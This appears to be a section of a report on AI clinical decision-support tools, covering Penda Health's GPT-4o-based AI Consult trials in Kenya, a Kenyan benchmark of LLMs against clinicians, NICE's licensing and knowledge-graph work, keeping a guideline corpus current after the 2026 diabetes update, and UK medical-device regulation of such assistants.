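Penda first ran the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also showed red too often for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have required much fuller notes than Penda's clinicians usually write, so the team relaxed that threshold. It added examples to the prompt so that missing vital signs would still show red. After clinicians' feedback in the first month, the team made further changes, such as stopping the tool from asking for tests that the clinics can't do. About 13% of clinicians' ratings of the alerts were negative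 in the first two weeks, and 4% to 7% in later weeks.

### Kenyan rules in the prompt

AI Consult sends GPT-4o instructions with each record, and these instructions contain all the Kenyan material. Korom and colleagues print them in full. The system has no guideline corpus and does no searching.

The treatment instructions cite Kenya's Ministry of Health guidelines and the World Health Organization's guidance on childhood illness as examples of the standard to apply, but they spell out rules for only two conditions, one of which is dehydration in children under five. Under that rule, a severely dehydrated two-year-old who weighs 12 kg would receive 360 ml of intravenous fluid over 30 minutes, then 840 ml over two and a half hours.

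The other is urinary infection, for which the first choices are nitrofurantoin and the cephalosporins. The prompt rules out co-trimoxazole as a first choice because it is used in managing tuberculosis. Co-trimoxazole contains trimethoprim, which NICE lists as a first choice when the risk of resistance is low, so a model that relied on British advice could go wrong here. The prompt also includes a note that Zefcolin, a local brand, is a cough syrup and not a cephalosporin. No foreign guideline would include that, and a model could easily mistake Zefcolin for a cephalosporin because of its name.

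The rest of the local material describes the clinics:

- The tool should not expect a blood pressure reading for a child under 12. Penda's clinics have no children's cuffs.
- It should not mark a test as missing if only a larger hospital would do it.
- For children between six months and five years, it should look for an arm measurement that detects malnutrition.
- When judging a diagnosis, it should consider which diseases are common locally, but without giving tropical diseases too much weight.

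Penda's clinical quality and IT teams developed the tool with the supplier of its records system, and the quality team wrote the original specification. Neither this study nor the later trial describes a procedure for revising the prompt when the Ministry changes a guideline. The prompt also contradicts itself at least once, calling for yellow in one passage and red in another for a patient with a breathing complaint and no recorded breathing rate. Someone still has to proofread the prompt, but it is short enough for a doctor to do so, which is an advantage over thousands of chunks.

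For malaria, HIV, high blood pressure and most other conditions, the tool depends on what GPT-4o learned about Kenyan guidance in training. In Lille, naming a guideline without supplying its text helped only modestly, so gaps would be expected, and Penda's clinicians reported some. One asked for an update with Kenyan guidelines after problems with meningitis, heart attack and hypertensive emergency. Others asked for current guidance on pregnancy and for suggestions of drugs that are available locally. These comments come from an anonymous survey that 36 of the 57 clinicians with the tool answered, so they show that gaps existed but not how common they were.

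### Fewer errors, judged from the notes

Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. After some clinicians left, 57 worked with it and 49 worked without it. According to the abstract, the study covered 39,849 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025, but the visits in the paper's two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main period, from 1 March. Its error rates are approximate because they were calculated from the published relative and absolute reductions.

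| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with it | Relative fall (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Even with the tool, about half of the visits had a treatment error. The standard was strict and counted a somewhat unsuitable drug or a small dosing mistake as an error. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Because the raters were blinded, their disagreement is more likely to have obscured the difference between the groups than to have created it.

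The bigger worry is that the raters saw only the clinicians' notes. The tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and those who had it wrote about 600 characters per visit by the end, compared with 490 for the others. Fuller notes may help explain why history-taking improved most. They explain the improvement in treatment less well, because removing an unnecessary drug changes what the patient takes home. Clinicians with the tool also spent longer on each visit, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

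The gains depended on management as well as software. In February, before Penda began coaching its staff, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Penda then told each clinician how often they left a red alert unresolved and how they ranked among their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. A hospital that installed similar software without coaching should expect smaller gains.

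Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated by clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Penda's safety reports included two deaths, one in each group. The tool had generated red alerts in both cases, but the clinician in the control group could not see them, and it is unclear whether the other clinician saw them. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

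### What localisation contributed

The study compared using AI Consult with not using it. No group used the same model without the Kenyan material or with another country's guidance, so none of the 16% or 13% can be attributed to localisation. Korom and colleagues say, from their experience as developers, that describing the setting and local guidelines in the prompt was helpful, but the study did not measure this.

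Many of the published alerts would have been correct in any country. One flagged anaemia that a clinician had overlooked in a toddler's blood test. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credits the tool with her referral of an infant with an unusual heart sound, and a specialist then confirmed a heart defect. Neither case required a Kenyan guideline. The note on Zefcolin did depend on local facts, but there is no count of how many alerts did.

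Local knowledge may have helped most by preventing bad alerts. If a tool kept recommending scans the clinic doesn't offer, clinicians would soon start closing every alert, including the useful ones. This explanation is plausible and fits Penda's account of the tool's early versions, but other changes were made at the same time.

Penda could test fairly cheaply whether the Kenyan guideline passages in AI Consult's prompt improve its alerts. AI Consult has a silent mode, used for Penda's control group, that generates alerts without showing them. The company could run the same records through the prompt with and without the Kenyan passages, then ask Kenyan doctors which alerts they would want to see. A third version with British or American rules would show how much using the wrong country's guidance worsens the alerts.

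### A randomised trial of treatment failure

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in June 2026, reports a later trial that measured patient outcomes. The trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Between April and July 2025 the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and called them 3 and 14 days after the visit. They defined treatment failure as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six family physicians registered in Kenya judged each possible case without knowing the clinician's group.

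Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The estimate changes direction because the clinics were unevenly split between the two groups. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the tool's group but only 9% of the controls. The adjusted estimate is a poor basis for claiming a benefit because it depends so much on the adjustment and its confidence interval includes 1, which means no effect.

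The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, a large effect to expect from a tool that had cut treatment errors by about an eighth. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible range for the tool's effect at 13 fewer to 1 more failure per 1,000 patients. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

Two features of the trial may have reduced the difference between the groups. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, and in a review of 1,000 red alerts, clinicians had followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. It also began four days after the first study ended, in the same clinics, so some control clinicians had probably used AI Consult already. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians learned from the tool. By the end of their study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert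 at the first check had fallen from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had it.

The notes again improved. In 2,000 reviewed visits, the physicians were more likely to rate the treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool (odds ratio 1.71). They also judged 91.8% of the 1,000 red alerts to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. This is the best evidence so far that the alerts suited local practice, because Kenyan physicians were judging advice for Kenyan patients. However, they rated safety and suitability in general, and the trial did not report how many alerts contradicted a Kenyan guideline.

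The trial found no difference between the groups in malaria or childhood malnutrition. A large effect of local guidance might have shown there, because both problems are far more common in Kenya than in the countries that dominate the training text. The numbers were small, though, with only 59 prescriptions for malaria drugs across both groups.

Penda and its clinicians are largely responsible for AI Consult. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that the tool fell outside its remit. The researchers published the prompt and kept a record of its versions, so outsiders can at least see which rules the tool was using.

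### Models and doctors on 507 Kenyan cases

The Penda studies tested clinicians with and without a tool, while *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose models with clinicians directly. Nurses in three Kenyan counties wrote thousands of short cases from their own work, and the researchers sampled 507, ranging from newborn care to surgery. Fifty-one medical graduates had written replies by hand, as if advising a nurse. Five models answered the same cases in July and August 2025. The researchers told each model in the prompt that it was a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and should use local guidelines where appropriate.

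Six family physicians with at least ten years' experience in Kenya rated the replies from 1 to 5 without being told who wrote them. The table gives the mean scores, where higher is always better.

| Quality rated | Clinicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| No critical omissions | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
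| Regard to regional, cultural and resource factors | 4.33 | 4.86 (o3, the highest) |
| No irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

The gap is large, but the comparison was uneven. More than half of the clinicians had under a year's experience. Their typical reply was 100 words long, while the models' ranged from 377 to 1,015. A doctor advising a nurse can leave out what any nurse knows, and the physicians rating the replies may have counted that as an omission. Mwaniki and colleagues accept that the two tasks were not equivalent and that the raters may have guessed which replies came from a model. Agreement between the paired raters was also weak, with some kappa values close to zero.

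The clinicians matched the models on leaving out irrelevant content and nearly matched them on avoiding demographic bias. They trailed o3 by about half a point on regional factors but by almost two points on guidelines. They seem to have known their setting well but written down too little of the standard advice.

### Why US bias did not show

Both this benchmark and the Lille test included OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, which strongly favoured American guidance in the Lille test. The models' preference can't have weakened between the two, so the difference in results must come from the tests.

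The choice of cases probably matters most. The Lille team picked only situations in which guidelines conflict, while the Kenyan nurses wrote about whatever they saw. Much of the right advice for a feverish baby or a bleeding wound is the same in Nairobi and Boston. If a model followed American rules on one case in ten and lost two points each time, its average would fall by only 0.2, for example from 4.7 to 4.5, and would still be far above the clinicians' average. A model can therefore have a high average and still be seriously biased on the few questions where countries differ.

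The prompt must have helped too, since it named Kenya and asked for local guidelines. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because stating the region in the Google test did not close the gap between American and international cases. Mwaniki and colleagues did not run the models without the Kenyan instruction, so their results don't show how much it helped.

The marking was also more forgiving. In Lille, an answer had to match one particular recommendation. The Kenyan physicians rated alignment with "established medical guidelines and evidence", which did not have to be Kenyan. An answer that followed a sound American guideline could score 4 or 5 if the physician thought it reasonable and the clinic could carry it out. A long answer could also mention several options, including the local choice.

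A health ministry can't tell from a broad rating of this kind whether a model will follow the ministry's policy on, say, co-trimoxazole. To find out, someone would have to pick out the cases where Kenyan and American guidance differ and mark the answers against the Kenyan text. The researchers have made their data public, and the nurses wrote thousands of cases beyond the 507, so the material for such a test may already exist.

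## NICE as owner and maintainer of the guideline corpus

Penda's staff wrote their Kenyan rules into a prompt short enough for a doctor to proofread. A British assistant usually needs hundreds of guidelines. NICE owns the copyright in its guidelines, so it decides who may build on them, and whenever it updates one, everyone who keeps a copy has to update theirs.

### Who may build on NICE guidance

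For most uses in the UK, NICE lets people and companies copy and publish its guidance, and sell products that contain it, under the UK Open Content Licence. The licence is free and has no end date. Users judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and NICE asks them to fill in a form about how they plan to use the guidance.

This licence does not cover AI use, in the UK or abroad, so a developer needs separate permission. NICE changed its wording on how to get that permission at least twice between early 2026 and July.

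| Wording | Route for AI use | BNF and CKS |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI request form, written permission and a signed licence | NICE forwards the request to the owner |
| Spring 2026 | Licence through NICE's API only | Developer applies to each owner |
| July 2026 | API application form, or an email for any other AI use | Outside the licence |

In early 2026, NICE ruled out any AI use of its content without written permission and a signed agreement. By spring, it required developers to take the content through its API. In July it also began accepting requests by email, so a hospital that wants to load a few guidelines as PDFs can apply without building a connection to the API. Applicants must explain how they plan to use AI, how they will use its output and where that output will be available. The July wording doesn't mention a signed agreement for email requests, but that is weak evidence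 that NICE has become more willing to grant permission.

None of the three versions defines an AI purpose. A GP who attaches a guideline to a chatbot, as the Lille researchers did, is using AI on NICE content. NICE probably doesn't intend to license individual GPs, and its open licence doesn't affect copyright exceptions such as fair dealing, but the wording doesn't settle whether a GP would need a licence for this.

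The API is free for use in the UK. NICE offers a full licence for four years, a pilot licence for one year and a test licence for three months. Any use abroad except personal research and study requires a licence and a fee, according to NICE's *Use of our content internationally*. An international product such as Heidi Evidence would presumably have to pay to show NICE's text to doctors in Sydney.

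Permission from NICE doesn't cover the BNF or CKS. Developers have to ask Pharmaceutical Press for the BNF and Agilio Software for CKS, even though NICE commissions CKS. An assistant for British GPs may therefore need three agreements before it can answer ordinary questions about treatment and doses.

### May a model reword a recommendation?

The open licence generally lets developers edit NICE's material, but they may not "amend or adapt the wording or structure" of an individual recommendation. This is a sensible safety rule, but it is hard to reconcile with an assistant that writes its own answers, because almost every answer rewords a recommendation.

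A developer could argue that a summary is a separate text, like a paragraph in a textbook, and doesn't alter the original recommendation. NICE could reply that a doctor who reads only the summary gets an adapted recommendation under NICE's name. Both arguments are plausible, and the terms of the open licence don't resolve the disagreement.

The API licence template that NICE publishes dates from August 2017, before chatbots of this kind existed, and has no clause on AI. If anything, it is stricter than NICE's open licence. It incorporates that licence, including the ban on altering recommendations, and its definition of "use" excludes adaptation. Each website must also carry a notice that the distributor "cannot alter the content in any way". Oddly, NICE sends AI developers to the API licence even though the open licence it incorporates excludes AI. The template does have an appendix in which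 each applicant describes the service and its quality assurance, so permission to generate answers may go there.

NICE must have accepted some rewording in practice, since it gave AutoMedica a test licence and Heidi names NICE as a partner. But NICE doesn't appear to have published those agreements or a separate AI licence, so other developers can't see what safeguards it required.

Under NICE's international terms (NICE, 2018), a product "drawing heavily on NICE content" counts as an adaptation and needs its own agreement. NICE's *Use of our content for AI purposes* describes an adaptation licence that allows the holder to modify the content and combine it with other material. The published UK terms have no equivalent.

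Until NICE clarifies this, the cautious design is to print the full recommendation, word for word, under the generated answer. Copying single lines, as the UCLH system does with its hospital's own guidelines, might not be enough, because the ban covers structure as well as wording. For example, printing only the first bullet of NICE's thyroid recommendation would omit the sentence about FT3 below the list.

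### What NICE disclaims

NICE supplies its content "as is" and, as far as the law allows, accepts no liability for errors, omissions or any injury from its use. It doesn't guarantee that the content suits a developer's purpose or that the supply will continue. Under the API template, it isn't liable when a licensee's own system corrupts the text. If a developer's conversion moved the FT3 sentence under the wrong bullet, NICE would regard the mistake as the developer's. Licensees must also cover any losses NICE suffers because they broke the licence.

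A licence from NICE isn't an endorsement. The only wording NICE approves for a company to describe its status is "Licensed provider of NICE syndicated content". But the licence template also requires the company to show the NICE logo prominently with the content wherever possible, as long as this doesn't imply approval. Many doctors would probably take a logo above an answer to mean that NICE had checked it, even with a disclaimer underneath.

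NICE agrees where the attribution will appear before a service goes live, reviews press releases that mention the licence, asks for a due diligence form and can require access to the product. These checks do not test whether the answers are right. NICE offers a separate content assurance service, in which its experts check a product's use of NICE content for accuracy and context. That service suits a leaflet better than an assistant, because an assistant writes a new answer to every question and reviewers could check only a sample.

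NICE helps other countries adapt its guidelines to their own health systems, formally approves the finished guidelines and lets those countries put the NICE logo on them. It doesn't seem to offer anything similar for software.

### From documents to a knowledge graph

Developers currently have to cut NICE's documents into usable pieces themselves, as the University College London team did. NICE's *Business Case* (2025), which went to its board that May, proposed that NICE do this instead, through a "knowledge platform" that would store 25 years of guidance as separate, labelled components and supply them to other software through an API. NICE asked for £2.4 million over two years. It expected the platform to cost £433,000 a year to run from 2027–28 and hoped to see most of the benefits by then. NICE (2025) reported that July that the board had approved the plan.

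The business case scored the main risks by likelihood and impact. Loss of funding scored highest, at 16. Doing nothing scored 15, because NICE might fall behind its users and lose relevance. Underestimating the disruption from AI scored 12.

Some of the early work was on language. By September 2025, NICE had studied how its recommendations express their strength (NICE, 2025), and by December it had agreed a controlled vocabulary, a fixed set of terms for labelling content (NICE, 2025). If each recommendation had a field marked "offer" or "consider", developers could use software to check generated answers against that field and catch errors like the one O4-Mini made over mirror therapy.

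NICE's March roadmap, *Data by design* (2026), extends the approach to the rest of its data, including evidence summaries and work schedules. NICE would break each piece of information into its component parts, store it once and keep it traceable to its source. The first year covers standards, governance and platforms, and the second, 2027–28, covers wider reuse. According to NICE's *Public Board Meeting* (2026), the board approved the principles but asked whether staff had the capacity and funding to carry them out. The cover paper, NICE's *Data by Design* (2026), left the detailed financial and legal implications to a later plan.

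The roadmap's proposed measures of success include faster production of guidance, staff training and more subscribers to NICE's content. None measures how quickly an update reaches the products built on that content, which is what matters to a doctor using one.

NICE and its supplier, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had planned to model only recommendations on the platform. NICE's *Knowledge Platform* (2026), a July board paper, reports that they now model every type of component in a knowledge graph. NICE gives the general reason that this lets it connect and reuse a broader range of content.

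A guideline recommendation often can't be applied safely on its own, because it may depend on a definition in another section, a table, or a rationale that explains which patients the committee had in mind. For example, the 2026 diabetes guideline puts the advice to check each medicine's product information for precautions in pregnancy in the introductory text, not in the recommendation to offer the medicines. A graph containing only recommendations would omit that advice. If the graph also includes the introductory text and links it to the recommendation, software can retrieve both.

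In May 2026, NICE's *Public Board Meeting* (2026) recorded that phase one of the project was on track for the end of July. By July the project was in the tenth of 13 short stages, and NICE had a working first version that could search by keyword and by meaning. NICE's *Integrated Performance Report (IPR)* (2026) states that the graph held all lung cancer guidance and some of the guidance on type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease. The project was the only one of NICE's 11 corporate projects rated amber, because the handover from AWS had reached a critical point. The chief information officer, one of the project's two sponsors, had just left.

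The main gap was in version control. In the 2025 business case, NICE had expected its data models to "store, version, organise and interpret" content. The July 2026 paper lists versioning of individual components as extra work, along with a better taxonomy, whose labels could later be matched to the clinical codes in patients' records. NICE asked the board to approve up to £850,000 more for this work, excluding VAT. That would raise the supplier's costs from £1.7 million to £2.55 million, a 50% increase and the most the contract allows. AWS was still estimating the price, and NICE would have little room under this contract if the work proved harder than expected.

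NICE now describes these functions as essential, and they are essential for an assistant. With a version history for each component, a developer could ask NICE exactly what changed on a given day instead of having to work it out by comparing documents.

### One update, from publication to answer

NICE updates its guidelines often, and published six small updates in April and May 2026 alone. *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation* sets out NICE's aim to halve by 2030 the staff time that each piece of guidance takes. If NICE succeeds, updates could come faster.

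NICE made a larger change on 18 February 2026, when it revised its type 2 diabetes guideline, NG28. According to TM Magazine, the usual first treatment had been standard-release metformin alone. Diabetes on the Net notes that since 2022 NICE had also recommended early use of an SGLT-2 inhibitor for people at higher risk, such as those with heart failure. These drugs lower blood glucose and protect the heart and kidneys.

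NICE's *Initial medicines* (2026) now recommends offering adults with no other relevant condition two medicines from the start: modified-release metformin, which the body absorbs more slowly, and an SGLT-2 inhibitor. If metformin is unsuitable, it recommends offering the SGLT-2 inhibitor alone. Pulse lists these recommendations as 1.13.1 and 1.13.2. An assistant still using a January copy of the guideline would recommend metformin alone and cite a genuine but outdated NICE document.

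To prevent this, the developer must first notice the change. The API template requires licensees to refresh their copies at least every 24 hours, or immediately if NICE asks, and limits them to 1,000 requests an hour. At one request per document, fetching the 2,164 documents that the University College London team downloaded would take a little over two hours, so a nightly check is practical.

The software should compare the text itself, because the year printed after a recommendation is easy to misread. The year shows when NICE last reviewed the evidence. The current guideline therefore contains recommendations marked [2026], others marked [2015, amended 2026], and some with only an older year. A rule that deleted everything marked before 2026 would remove advice that is still in force. Developers also need to check the list of "minor changes", which in August 2022 included a new recommendation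 for people who start an SGLT-2 inhibitor before the age of 40.

A guideline corpus should also exclude consultation drafts, as the open licence does. NICE's *Type 2 diabetes in adults* (2025), a consultation draft from July, recommends "metformin" with an SGLT-2 inhibitor and suggests the modified-release form only if there are concerns about adherence. It carries NICE's copyright notice and a date, but has a row of Xs in place of the ISBN. Software that collected PDFs from the web could easily store it beside the final version.

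Once the software has found the new text, the developer removes the old chunks from the search index, adds the new ones and computes their embeddings. The developer must also delete any saved answers based on the old chunks. The old text should move to an archive, labelled with the dates on which it applied, because a hospital reviewing a prescription from 2025 needs the advice that applied then. Each chunk also needs a permanent identifier, because NICE reuses recommendation numbers, as it did with 1.2.11 in the hypertension guideline.

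The new treatment also affected other parts of the guideline. NICE reworded its recommendations on blood glucose targets to refer to an "initial medication regimen" instead of a single drug. A developer who replaced only the recommendations on medicines would leave the corpus inconsistent. NICE can also move advice between guidelines. In August 2019, it removed the recommendations on high blood pressure from the diabetes guideline and referred readers to the hypertension guideline.

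### Passages that depend on the change

CKS, the BNF and local guidelines all give advice on diabetes, and each is updated on its own timetable. *Management of type 2 diabetes in adults* (2026), a journal summary, cites a CKS page from January 2026 alongside the guideline of 18 February. That page covers diagnosis, so it may not have needed updating, but a CKS page on treatment from the same date would have needed it.

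A developer can search these sources for "metformin" and "SGLT-2" and ask a pharmacist to read the matching passages. The developer can't rewrite CKS or the BNF, but can mark a passage as older than the guideline or withhold it until its owner revises it. A hospital's own guideline should go back to the department that wrote it.

A recent summary can still contain outdated advice. iatroX's *type 2 diabetes* (2026), a guideline summary on a vendor's website, was labelled as incorporating the 2026 update, but its review date was 13 February, five days before NICE published it. The summary put standard-release metformin first and gave SGLT-2 inhibitors as first-line treatment for people at high cardiovascular risk or with heart disease. A corpus that included it would contain superseded advice labelled as new.

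Deleting every mention of standard-release metformin would also be a mistake. NICE has replaced its recommendation to start most people on it, but NICE (2026) advises people who already take it to continue if it works, and to switch if they can't tolerate it or would prefer the newer form. NICE's *Prescribing guide* adds that standard-release tablets, which can be crushed, or liquid metformin may be preferable for people who have trouble swallowing. Many patients will correctly go on taking standard-release metformin for years, so the BNF's doses for it have to stay in the corpus.

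The test questions need to cover both groups. A small set for this update might look like this:

| Patient | Current advice | Likely fault if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Newly diagnosed, no other relevant condition | Modified-release metformin and an SGLT-2 inhibitor | The old chunk is still in the index, or the model is relying on memory |
| The same, but can't take metformin | SGLT-2 inhibitor alone | The search missed the second recommendation |
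| Takes standard-release metformin, which works well | Continue it | The model applied the new rule to everyone |
| Takes standard-release metformin but can't tolerate it | Switch to modified-release | The search missed the advice on reviewing medicines |
| Newly diagnosed, has trouble swallowing | Standard-release or liquid metformin may be preferable | The corpus lacks the prescribing guide |

An automatic test that only checked for the words "standard-release" would fail correct answers to the third and fifth questions. The developer should also rerun some questions on unrelated topics, since a change to the index can push other chunks out of the top ten. If a doctor asks only "which metformin?", the assistant should ask whether the patient already takes it, or give both answers.

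Apart from any regulatory approval, the last step is to tell users which version of the guideline they are getting. The open licence requires long-lived products to state that NICE's information was accurate when the product was issued, but that isn't enough for a guideline that can change overnight. A line above the answer could read "NICE guideline NG28, reviewed 18 February 2026, last checked today", and change to a warning if the nightly check failed. For a change this large, the assistant could also alert doctors who had recently asked about first treatment.

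### Who should keep the corpus current

When the diabetes guideline changed in February 2026, everyone with a copy had to find the changes. If the 51 hospital trusts in the study of antibiotic guidelines each ran a separate assistant, 51 people would have to do this, and some would find the changes late.

NICE is best placed to maintain its own text because it knows what has changed before anyone else does. It could publish a machine-readable list of changed components with each update. But it can't maintain everything an assistant needs. Its graph covered only a few topics in July 2026, it doesn't own CKS or the BNF, and it has no reason to know local details such as the on-call contacts at a hospital in Oxford. NICE is also preparing its own assistant, a Copilot agent meant to give clinicians access to its guidance when they need it. The agent was awaiting internal testing in July. If NICE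 released it widely, it would compete with the companies that license NICE's content.

Vendors can obtain several licences and pay people to combine the sources, as AutoMedica did for its test. But customers can't easily see how well a vendor does this, and the iatroX page shows how little a label can mean. NICE may also end access to the API with 30 days' notice, or immediately if the licensee breaks the terms. The vendor would then receive no more updates through the API, and the template requires only "reasonable steps" to warn users about the age of the text.

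A hospital has to maintain its local guidance because nobody else can. Asking it to maintain about 300 national guidelines as well makes little sense.

A shared national service could save hospitals from each repeating the same work. It would combine NICE's guidance with CKS and the BNF, link the passages that depend on one another, run the test questions and give every hospital the same version. A serious drawback is that a mistake would reach every hospital at the same time, although the correction would too. The larger obstacle is that three owners would have to agree on terms and somebody would have to fund the service.

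The closest project under way is the Single National Formulary, a planned common list of medicines for the NHS. NICE and NHS England have begun working on it together, and NICE expects its structured guidance to be reused there. But the government intends to abolish NHS England, so it is somewhat unclear who would run such a service.

The best arrangement is probably for each issuer to maintain its own text and for a national service to combine the texts. Hospitals would add their local guidance, and vendors would compete on search and the quality of their answers. This would make errors easier to trace. If an assistant gave wrong advice about metformin, the version record would show whether the national copy was out of date or the vendor's software had misread a correct copy.

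### Open access or licences

The strongest argument for open access is that the public has already paid for the guidance. NICE's *Reuse of public sector information policy and complaints procedure* (2025) explains that the Re-use of Public Sector Information Regulations 2015, which apply to NICE, set out how public bodies make information available for others to use. Income is a weak reason for restricting access, because NICE's content subscriptions bring in only about £100,000 a year, less than a quarter of what the knowledge platform will cost to run. This income may grow, as NICE hopes to increase it and plans more content partnerships.

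Licensing restrictions also mainly affect developers who ask for permission. A general-purpose model can answer from whatever NICE text was in its training data or turns up in a web search, even though that text may be out of date. A hospital team that wants to use the current text has to wait for approval. Licensing can hinder independent testing too. Google, for example, could not publish the half of its medicines questions that came from the BNF.

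The argument for licensing is that it gives NICE control over its content after release. NICE knows who its licensees are, can tell them to replace a faulty recommendation immediately, and can cut off a product that misuses its content. The API licence requires the daily refresh, whereas someone who downloads a PDF has no duty to update it. One of the aims in NICE's business case was to reduce reuse "outside of managed subscription processes", and safety is a reasonable justification for that.

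Charging for use of the guidance abroad is easier to defend than restricting its use at home, because foreign companies' customers have not paid for it through British taxes. NICE also writes the guidance for the NHS in England, so an assistant that applied it in Nairobi without adaptation could make the same mistake as general models that apply American rules in other countries. A fee alone wouldn't prevent this, but the licence could require the product to label the guidance as English.

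Within the UK, the licence conditions seem more valuable than the approval process. NICE could give any developer who registers immediate access to a versioned feed, on condition that the product refreshes daily and shows each recommendation in full with its date. NICE would still have a list of users and the power to withdraw their access. It would lose the chance to reject a poor product before launch, but its published process doesn't test a product's answers at that stage anyway.

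## UK regulation of assistants whose guidelines and models change

An assistant's answers can change after a hospital has bought it, because NICE revises guidelines and AI companies replace their models. Medical device law in Great Britain developed around products that change little after they go on sale. It applies to a guideline assistant only if the assistant is a medical device, and Heidi, for example, has designed its British product to avoid being one.

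### When an assistant becomes a medical device

Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating a disease. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* explains that this intended purpose comes from the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and advertising, which describe what the product does, who should use it and how its output should influence decisions. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 set the rules in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows EU regulations.

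For a guideline assistant, the regulatory line falls roughly between looking up text and advising on a patient. If a doctor asks what blood pressure target NICE sets for people aged 80 and over, an assistant that displays the recommendation is only looking up text. If it reads an 82-year-old woman's record and advises against a higher dose, it is contributing to her treatment. Cases in between are harder to classify. A doctor can type the woman's age, blood pressure and kidney function into a tool sold only for looking things up, and the model may well answer with advice about her.

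A company would be unwise to rely on a disclaimer such as "for information only" under a treatment plan, because it probably won't settle whether the advice counts as medical. Participants in the MHRA's February 2026 workshop gave weight to labels and wording when they discussed products in the abstract, but they judged concrete examples mainly by what the product did. They thought advice to walk 10,000 steps a day was normally lifestyle advice but could be medical advice for a patient taking a drug for obesity. These were the participants' opinions and not MHRA policy.

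The MHRA has been more definite about AI scribes. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, MHRA guidance does not treat some products as devices if they are meant solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A tool that only finds and displays guidelines seems even further from treatment, but the guidance doesn't cover it.

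Software that qualifies as a medical device goes into one of four risk classes (I, IIa, IIb or III). The manufacturer of an ordinary Class I product declares its compliance itself, while an independent organisation, called an Approved Body, assesses products in the higher classes. Software that allows "direct diagnosis" belongs in a higher class, but an assistant that suggests treatments without diagnosing might still be Class I under the current rules. Experts advising the Airlock pointed out that nobody verifies the stated purpose of a Class I device when it enters the market.

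American law defines medical devices differently. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a health professional's decisions is not a device if it meets certain conditions. It may use the patient's details, but it must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let the professional review the basis for each recommendation so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. In January 2026 the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, further relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate. Software that advises patients directly is not exempt.

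This difference may help explain why OpenEvidence can offer connections to patient records in American hospitals while Heidi keeps its record linking switched off in Britain. The American rule favours assistants that cite their sources, which suits grounded assistants, but it is based on the assumption that doctors will read the citations.

### A scribe that went beyond its purpose

The AI Airlock's second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and selected seven products from 51 applications. None of the seven was a guideline assistant, though SmartGuideline, which produced no hallucinations in its test, had taken part in the pilot. The closest of the seven was TORTUS, an AI scribe that drafts notes and letters, which its maker had declared a Class I device for documentation.

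TORTUS's maker wanted to know how often the scribe did more than document. For example, an invented diagnosis in a note could influence treatment even though the product was not designed to diagnose. According to the MHRA's programme report, the test found signs of such out-of-scope content in about 39% of real notes without active safeguards and about 20% with them.

The figures in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) look much less alarming. Out-of-scope content appeared in 2.9% of the pieces of text in the real notes, and a system that removes hallucinations cut this to 1.3%. The two sets of figures are compatible. If each note had 17 pieces, each with an independent 2.9% chance of containing out-of-scope content, about 39% of notes would contain some, compared with 20% at the 1.3% rate. A low error rate per piece can therefore affect a large share of documents,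 and the same would be true of long answers from a guideline assistant.

TORTUS's maker ran the tests and analysed the results itself, so the rates need independent confirmation. They also don't transfer directly to guideline assistants, which do a different job. The equivalent fault in a guideline assistant would be an answer that starts by quoting NICE and ends by telling the doctor what to prescribe for her patient. A developer could sample real answers each month and count how many do this.

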